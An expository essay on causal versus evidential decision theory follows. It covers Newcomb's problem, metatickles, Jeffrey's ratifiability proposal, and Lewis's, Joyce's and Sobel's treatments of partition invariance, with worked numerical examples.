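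Eells thinks a rational agent always has a substitute for the tickle, which he calls a *metatickle*: her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Since she is rational, whatever made her predictable must influence her choice through what she believes and wants. So when she knows her beliefs and desires, her choice should provide no further evidence about the prediction.

Lewis replied that decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know their own minds. Huttegger answers that causal theory is demanding too, since it expects agents to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He says we should compare the best version of each theory.

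The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the harder problem that deliberation may not produce the self-knowledge Eells needs. In his model, as Huttegger describes it, an agent leans more and more towards whichever act currently has the higher desirability. Her choice stops being evidence about the box only as she becomes certain what she will do. If she starts out undecided, taking one box looks far better, so she leans towards it, and the correlation weakens as she does. When taking one box raises the probability of the million by exactly 0.001, the two acts are equally desirable and she stops, almost sure that she will take one box but still not fully decided.

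Huttegger objects that the agent has no reason to stop there. Her choice is still evidence about the box, so she can learn more by examining her own attitudes. In his revised model, she continues until the correlation disappears, and then she settles on taking both boxes, regardless of where she started. This result requires her to believe that only her beliefs, desires and decision rule determine her choice. If she thinks the billionaire knows something about her that she can't discover by introspection, the correlation can persist. In Briggs's version, the agent doesn't know the billionaire's methods, so it would be hard to rule this out.

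Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, argues that Eells's defence would fail even if deliberation always removed the correlation. He imagines sitting in a cinema, wanting popcorn but nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He believes that the screen flashes a subliminal advertisement when, and only when, there is popcorn, and he is almost certain that he will go for some only if the advertisement influences him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so Jeffrey's rule recommends it. As he becomes surer that he will go, he also becomes surer that there is popcorn. Eventually he expects popcorn whether or not he goes, so the correlation has disappeared, but he is on his way to a vendor who, on his original evidence, has almost certainly sold out.

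This example is a serious problem for Eells. In Newcomb's problem, removing the correlation is enough, because taking both boxes is better whatever the closed box contains. Going for popcorn is better only if there is some, so it matters what the agent believes when the correlation disappears. Huttegger's result also relies on two-boxing being better in both states, and he doesn't claim that the two theories always agree.

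### Jeffrey's retreat to ratifiability

Jeffrey himself came to reject one-boxing. Skyrms writes in his *Preface to this edition* (2016), for a reissue of Eells's book, that Jeffrey thought causal theory gave the right answer. Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) reports that cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the most desirable act is not always the one to choose. Jeffrey proposed a solution within his own framework in the second edition of his book (1983).

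He proposed that agents should choose *ratifiable* acts. An act is ratifiable if it is still the best one on the supposition that you have finally chosen it. Suppose you have decided to take one box. You are then 90% confident of the million, so taking one box is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000. You would do better to switch. If you have decided to take both, you are 10% confident of the million. Taking both is then worth 101,000 and taking one is worth 100,000, so you would stick with your decision, and only taking both is ratifiable.

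Skyrms makes the definition precise. Let K range over states that the agent cannot influence. The value of an act B to someone who has learned that she will do A is

U(B|A) = Σ P(K|A) des(BK).

A is ratifiable if U(A|A) is at least as high as U(B|A) for every alternative B. U(A|A) equals des(A), but U(B|A) weights B's outcomes by P(K|A) rather than P(K|B).

This test is not partition invariant. If we ignore the restriction on K and use "right" and "wrong" as the states, one-boxing passes the test and two-boxing fails it. Whether you have decided to take one box or both, the prediction is 90% likely to be right, so taking one box is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000. This definition therefore works in Jeffrey's framework only if we add Savage's distinction between acts and states. Skyrms remarks that once we have the right states, the simplest way to find the best act is to maximise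 Savage's expected utility.

Jeffrey's own version, as Sobel sets it out, avoids this difficulty by separating the decision from the act. You might decide to take one box and then, through a slip, take both. Jeffrey supposes that you have made a particular decision and then applies his ordinary rule to each act, so the choice of partition doesn't affect the result. The method recommends taking both boxes if, once you know your decision, a slip would give you no evidence about the prediction.

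Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which failing to carry out a decision would be informative. Two prisoners who think alike must each confess or stay silent. They get −4 each if both confess and −1 each if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets 0 and the other gets −10. Confessing is better whatever the other prisoner does. But suppose anything that stopped one of them from carrying out a decision would probably affect the other in the same way. Even after deciding to confess, a prisoner would then take his own silence as a sign that the other was silent too. Silence is therefore worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so silence is ratifiable and confessing is not.

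Jeffrey was still sure that the prisoner should confess, but Sobel reports that Jeffrey gave up ratifiability as a general solution while finishing the second edition. Sobel finds it hard to imagine what these shared slips would be, but thinks the case only has to be possible. He also shows that in a natural version of the popcorn case, going is ratifiable and staying is not.

In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey accepts that ratifiability broke down and doubts that Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all. He thinks an agent who sees her act as the product of a hidden state that also explains the prediction is trying to discover what she will do rather than decide it. He also complains that such problems give too much information. If we know the probability of each prediction given each act, and of each act given each prediction, we can work out how likely the agent is to choose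 each act. But that probability ought to change as she makes up her mind.

The complaint about information doesn't apply to every version of the problem. If a version specifies only how accurately the billionaire predicts each choice, and not how probable the choices are, Jeffrey's original rule still recommends taking one box.

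## Causal theories that need a chosen partition and one that does not

While Jeffrey tried to justify two-boxing within his own framework, Lewis and Skyrms wrote new rules. In both, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) des(AK),

where the sum runs over a special partition. For Lewis, its members are *dependency hypotheses*. Each one is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the available acts, including the respects in which they don't depend on them. For Skyrms, each K is a full description of the factors that affect how the agent's acts turn out but that she can't influence.

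In Newcomb's problem, the two columns of the contents table correspond to the two dependency hypotheses, because the contents of the closed box determine how much each choice would get you. With even odds, the rule therefore gives the same values as Savage's rule did for that table, 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both.

A dependency hypothesis can also specify chances. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, describes a coin with a two-to-one bias that is equally likely to be towards heads or tails. A bet that pays 6 for heads is worth 4 on the hypothesis that the bias is towards heads and 2 on the hypothesis that it is towards tails, so it is worth 3 overall.

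Applied to the same partition, Jeffrey's rule differs only in weighting each K by P(K|A) instead of P(K), so the two rules agree when the K's are probabilistically independent of the acts.

### Why other partitions give wrong answers

Lewis noticed that his formula fails badly if we replace the dependency hypotheses with some other partitions. Suppose all the worlds in each state have the same value, and every act is compatible with every state. Then for each state S, des(AS) is the value of the worlds in S, whichever act A we choose. The weights P(S) are also the same for every act, so the formula gives all acts the same total.

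For example, suppose you can choose a red or a blue raffle ticket, each with a prize worth 10. The red ticket has a 90% chance of winning and the blue one 10%. You think you are equally likely to pick either, so your overall probability of winning is 0.5. If you use "I win" and "I lose" as the states, the formula gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for both tickets. This calculation leaves out the fact that the red ticket makes winning more likely. Jeffrey's rule works with these states because it weights winning by 0.9 for the red ticket and 0.1 for the blue one.

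The problem is that the formula weights each cell by the unconditional probability P(S) but calculates the cell's value from probabilities conditional on the act and the state. A world w in the cell AS therefore gets a total weight of P(S) P(w|AS), which can depend on the partition. In Newcomb's problem, the possibility that you take one box and find the million has a weight of 0.5 if the states are the contents of the closed box, because 0.5 is the probability that the million is there. Its weight is 0.9 if the states are "prediction right" and "prediction wrong". Jeffrey weights each cell by P(S|A) instead, and P(S|A) P(w|AS) always equals P(w|A), so the partition makes no difference.

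Lewis avoids the problem by allowing only partitions of dependency hypotheses. Gallow (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Lewis also requires each K to be compatible with every available act, since des(AK) is otherwise undefined. Agents still have some choice of partition, because Gallow proves that dividing the K's more finely leaves the totals unchanged, provided that both partitions fix the chances given each act and the agent's conditional probabilities match those chances. For instance, dividing "the million is there" according to the colour of the billionaire's coat makes no difference.

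### Joyce's rule

Joyce wants a causal rule that works with any partition. His version uses *imaging*, a method Lewis introduced for supposing an act. Imaging on an act A moves the probability of each world where the agent doesn't do A to the nearest worlds where she does, which gives the probabilities P_A. Beliefs about causation determine which worlds count as nearest. The agent's choice can't change what is in the closed box, so if she takes both boxes and finds the million in one world, the million is still there in the nearest world where she takes only the closed box.

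With even odds on your choice and a billionaire who is right 90% of the time, imaging and conditioning give these probabilities:

| | One box, million | One box, empty | Both boxes, million | Both boxes, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before supposing anything | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional on taking one box | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaged on taking one box | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on taking one box discards the worlds where you take both and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging moves the probability of each discarded world to the most similar world where you take one box. The boxes' contents are the same in that world, so the chance that the opaque box contains a million stays at 0.5.

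Joyce's rule starts with single worlds:

U(A) = Σ P_A(w) des(w).

Now take any partition and group the worlds by its members E. For a world w in E, P_A(w) = P_A(E) P_A(w|E). So

U(A) = Σ_E P_A(E) Σ_{w in E} P_A(w|E) des(w)

= Σ_E P_A(E) U(AE),

where U(AE) stands for the inner sum. This is the proof of Jeffrey's invariance with P_A in place of probabilities conditional on A.

We can check the result with the states "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", for which Savage's rule gave the wrong answer. If you took one box, the prediction would be right if the million is there, which has probability 0.5, so P_A(right) is 0.5. Taking one box is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000. If you took both, the prediction would be right if the closed box is empty, which also has probability 0.5. Taking both is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000. Lewis's rule gives the same values with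 dependency hypotheses.

Each cell in this table settles how much money you get, so we could fill it with either U(AE) or des(AE), but the choice matters in coarser tables. The coarsest partition has one member, a proposition that is certain to be true. If we used P_A for the weights but kept Jeffrey's values for the cells, the single cell for taking one box would have a weight of 1 and a value of 900,000. The rule would then agree with evidential theory for this partition and with causal theory for the finer one. Joyce prevents this by using P_A for both the weights and the values.

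The proof also requires P_A to be a probability function. Stalnaker (1972), in *Letter to David Lewis*, suggested weighting results by the probability that they would follow if the agent did A, and noted that these weights form a probability distribution. In some of his papers, Sobel instead used a conditional that is true only if A would cause the result, or if the result already holds and would still hold if the agent did A. Schwarz (2021), in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, objects that the weights may then add up to less than 1. If an agent cares only about doing A, and values it at 1, doing A should be worth 1, but Sobel's weights could make it worth less.

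Sobel also proved a partition theorem that achieves invariance by another route. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s entry presents it, the formula is

U(A) = Σ P(S) U(A given S),

for any partition of states. The weights are unconditional, as in Savage's rule, and all the causal reasoning goes into U(A given S). To work this out, first assume that S is actually true, and then ask what would happen if you did A. You may find that S would no longer be true.

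If the prediction is in fact right, either you are taking one box and the million is there, or you are taking both and the closed box is empty. These are equally likely, so if you took one box, you would have an even chance of the million, worth 500,000. The same is true if the prediction is wrong. Weighting the two cases by 0.9 and 0.1 therefore gives 500,000 for taking one box, and the same method gives 501,000 for taking both.

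### Jeffrey's theory as an account of desire

Joyce presents his causal rule and Jeffrey's evidential rule as two cases of a more general rule. He agrees with Jeffrey that an agent should evaluate each act on the supposition that she does it. A *supposition function* describes how her probabilities change when she supposes something. Joyce requires the new probabilities to obey the laws of probability and to make the supposed proposition certain. They must also give each world where that proposition is true at least its original probability. Conditioning and imaging both meet these requirements.

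The general rule is to choose the act whose desirability is highest on the supposition that the agent does it. This rule gives evidential decision theory if she supposes acts by conditioning and causal decision theory if she supposes them by imaging. In both theories, an act's value is an average over worlds, so it doesn't depend on the partition.

Joyce concludes that Jeffrey's equation correctly describes which combinations of beliefs and desires are rational, including those an agent has under a supposition. But he thinks Jeffrey was wrong to tell agents to suppose their acts by conditioning when they make choices. In Joyce's view, "all value is news value" from some epistemic perspective, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree only about which perspective to use.

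Joyce claims that every theory of rational choice must be partition invariant, and adds that any partition-invariant theory must have the form of Jeffrey's equation. The second claim needs the further assumption that an act's value is a probability-weighted average. Without it, other rules can be invariant too, such as that of a very cautious agent who values each act by the worst world it could lead to. The worst world is the same however she divides the possibilities, but her rule doesn't have Jeffrey's form. This isn't a serious problem for Joyce, since both sides in this debate already accept expected utility.

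An evidentialist might object more strongly to the phrase "news value", because nobody receives news from the perspective P_A describes. Joyce's claim is easier to defend as the structural claim that values under either kind of supposition obey the same equation.

### Whether imaging hides the choice of partition

A sceptic might say that Joyce has only moved the problem. Lewis has to choose the right partition before he can apply his rule, and Joyce has to choose the right P_A. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives a formula that makes the connection clear. Lewis's rule is equivalent to averaging over worlds with

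P_A(w) = Σ P(K) P(w|AK).

Once we have chosen the K's, this P_A gives the same totals in every table, even if we chose badly. For example, if we use "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" as the K's, the formula gives a 0.9 probability of the million on the supposition that you take one box. Taking one box is then worth 900,000 in every table, including the one that lists the contents of the box. The invariance therefore doesn't show whether P_A represents your causal beliefs correctly.

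The objection is right that Joyce's rule requires causal judgement, but the rule still lets the agent use whatever states are convenient. Lewis's rule requires the states in her table to represent her causal beliefs, so she can't use "right" and "wrong" as her states even if she knows exactly how her choice affects them. Imaging also doesn't have to come from a partition, since an agent can judge which worlds are nearest without first listing dependency hypotheses.

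Gallow works out when the main causal formulas agree. The oldest, from Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, weights each outcome by the probability that it would result if the agent did A. It matches Lewis's formula under these conditions:

- For every act, there is a fact about which outcome would result.
- Each outcome settles everything the agent cares about and consists of an act together with a state.
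- Each dependency hypothesis lists the outcome that every act would have.

The first condition can fail when chance is involved. In Gallow's example, a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "if you bet, you would lose $99" and "if you bet, you would lose $100" are both false. Both have probability zero, so the oldest formula gives this terrible bet a value of zero. Lewis's formula requires only a fact about what the chances would be, and it gives the bet a value of −$99.50 if the coin is fair.

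Joyce's formula matches Lewis's if there is a fact about what the chances would be under each act, imaging uses those chances, and the agent's probabilities given each act and dependency hypothesis equal those chances. The last condition fails if she has information about the future. Suppose a reliable time traveller tells you that a fair coin will land heads. Lewis's formula conditions on everything you know, so under it a bet on heads is worth nearly the full prize. Under Joyce's formula, if imaging uses the chances, the bet is worth only half. Most people would probably want to use the tip, which favours Lewis's formula in this case.

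Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, argues for imaging on other grounds. Listwa thinks that Lewis, by conditioning on the act within each dependency hypothesis, shares the evidentialist's view of the agent as someone who produces evidence. On Listwa's account, only imaging makes a decision theory genuinely causal. So the choice between Lewis's formula and Joyce's can matter, even though they agree in ordinary cases.

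### One way of supposing for every decision

Elga, a causal decision theorist, proves that no single supposition function can give causalists all the verdicts they want. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose you think D is more likely than not. In the first case, you can raise your hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right. It seems obvious that you should raise it.

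In the second case, you have the same beliefs but different desires. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with those laws, guarantees that you raise your hand now. You strongly want H to be true, but you slightly prefer to keep your hand down. You can't influence what happened in 1900, so the reasoning that supports taking both boxes also supports keeping your hand down.

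If you raise your hand and D is true, then H is true. If you keep it down and H is true, then D is false. So, under any supposition function,

P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H), and P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D).

The theory gets the second case right, however much you care about H, only if P_raise(H) is no higher than P_down(H). In that case, P_raise(D) is no higher than P_down(not D). These are the probabilities of being right in the first case if you raise your hand and if you keep it down, respectively. So raising it can't be better according to the theory, which therefore gets the first case wrong.

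The proof covers Joyce's rule, and Lewis's too if the dependency hypotheses for both decisions produce the same P_A. It also covers evidential theory, but evidentialists are willing to reject the verdict in the second case. Elga considers letting the supposition function vary, so that the agent holds the laws fixed in the first case and the past fixed in the second. But it is hard to say in general how the decision determines what to hold fixed. Varying the function would also strengthen the sceptic's complaint about Joyce, because the agent would again need to make a special choice for each problem before calculating. The two cases are very unusual, though, and nothing similar arises in the exam or the raffle.

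### What evidential theory still saves

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes partition invariance as the merit of the evidential approach, and contrasts that approach with the many causal theories that restrict states and outcomes much as Savage's rule does. Joyce's rule has no such restrictions, so evidentialists can't claim invariance as an advantage over every causal theory.

Noncausal decision theorists can still claim to use fewer concepts. Lewis, a causalist, called their theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical". Causalists need something more, but they can choose where to add it. Lewis puts causation into the states and keeps ordinary probabilities, but he has to restrict the partition. Joyce allows any partition but needs a second way of supposing that an act is done.

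A variation on Newcomb's problem shows what the extra information is for. Suppose the billionaire uses a machine to fill the closed box after you choose, instead of predicting your choice. The machine puts in the million 90% of the time if you take one box and 10% if you take both. If you are equally likely to take one box or both, the four combinations of choice and contents have the same probabilities as before, so Jeffrey's rule again gives 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Joyce's rule now gives those values too, because your choice affects the contents.

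The choice is equally good evidence of the million in the machine and prediction cases, so evidential theory treats them alike and can do without P_A. Evidentialists consider this a sensible simplification, but causalists object that it ignores whether the choice causes the million, which they think should decide the matter.
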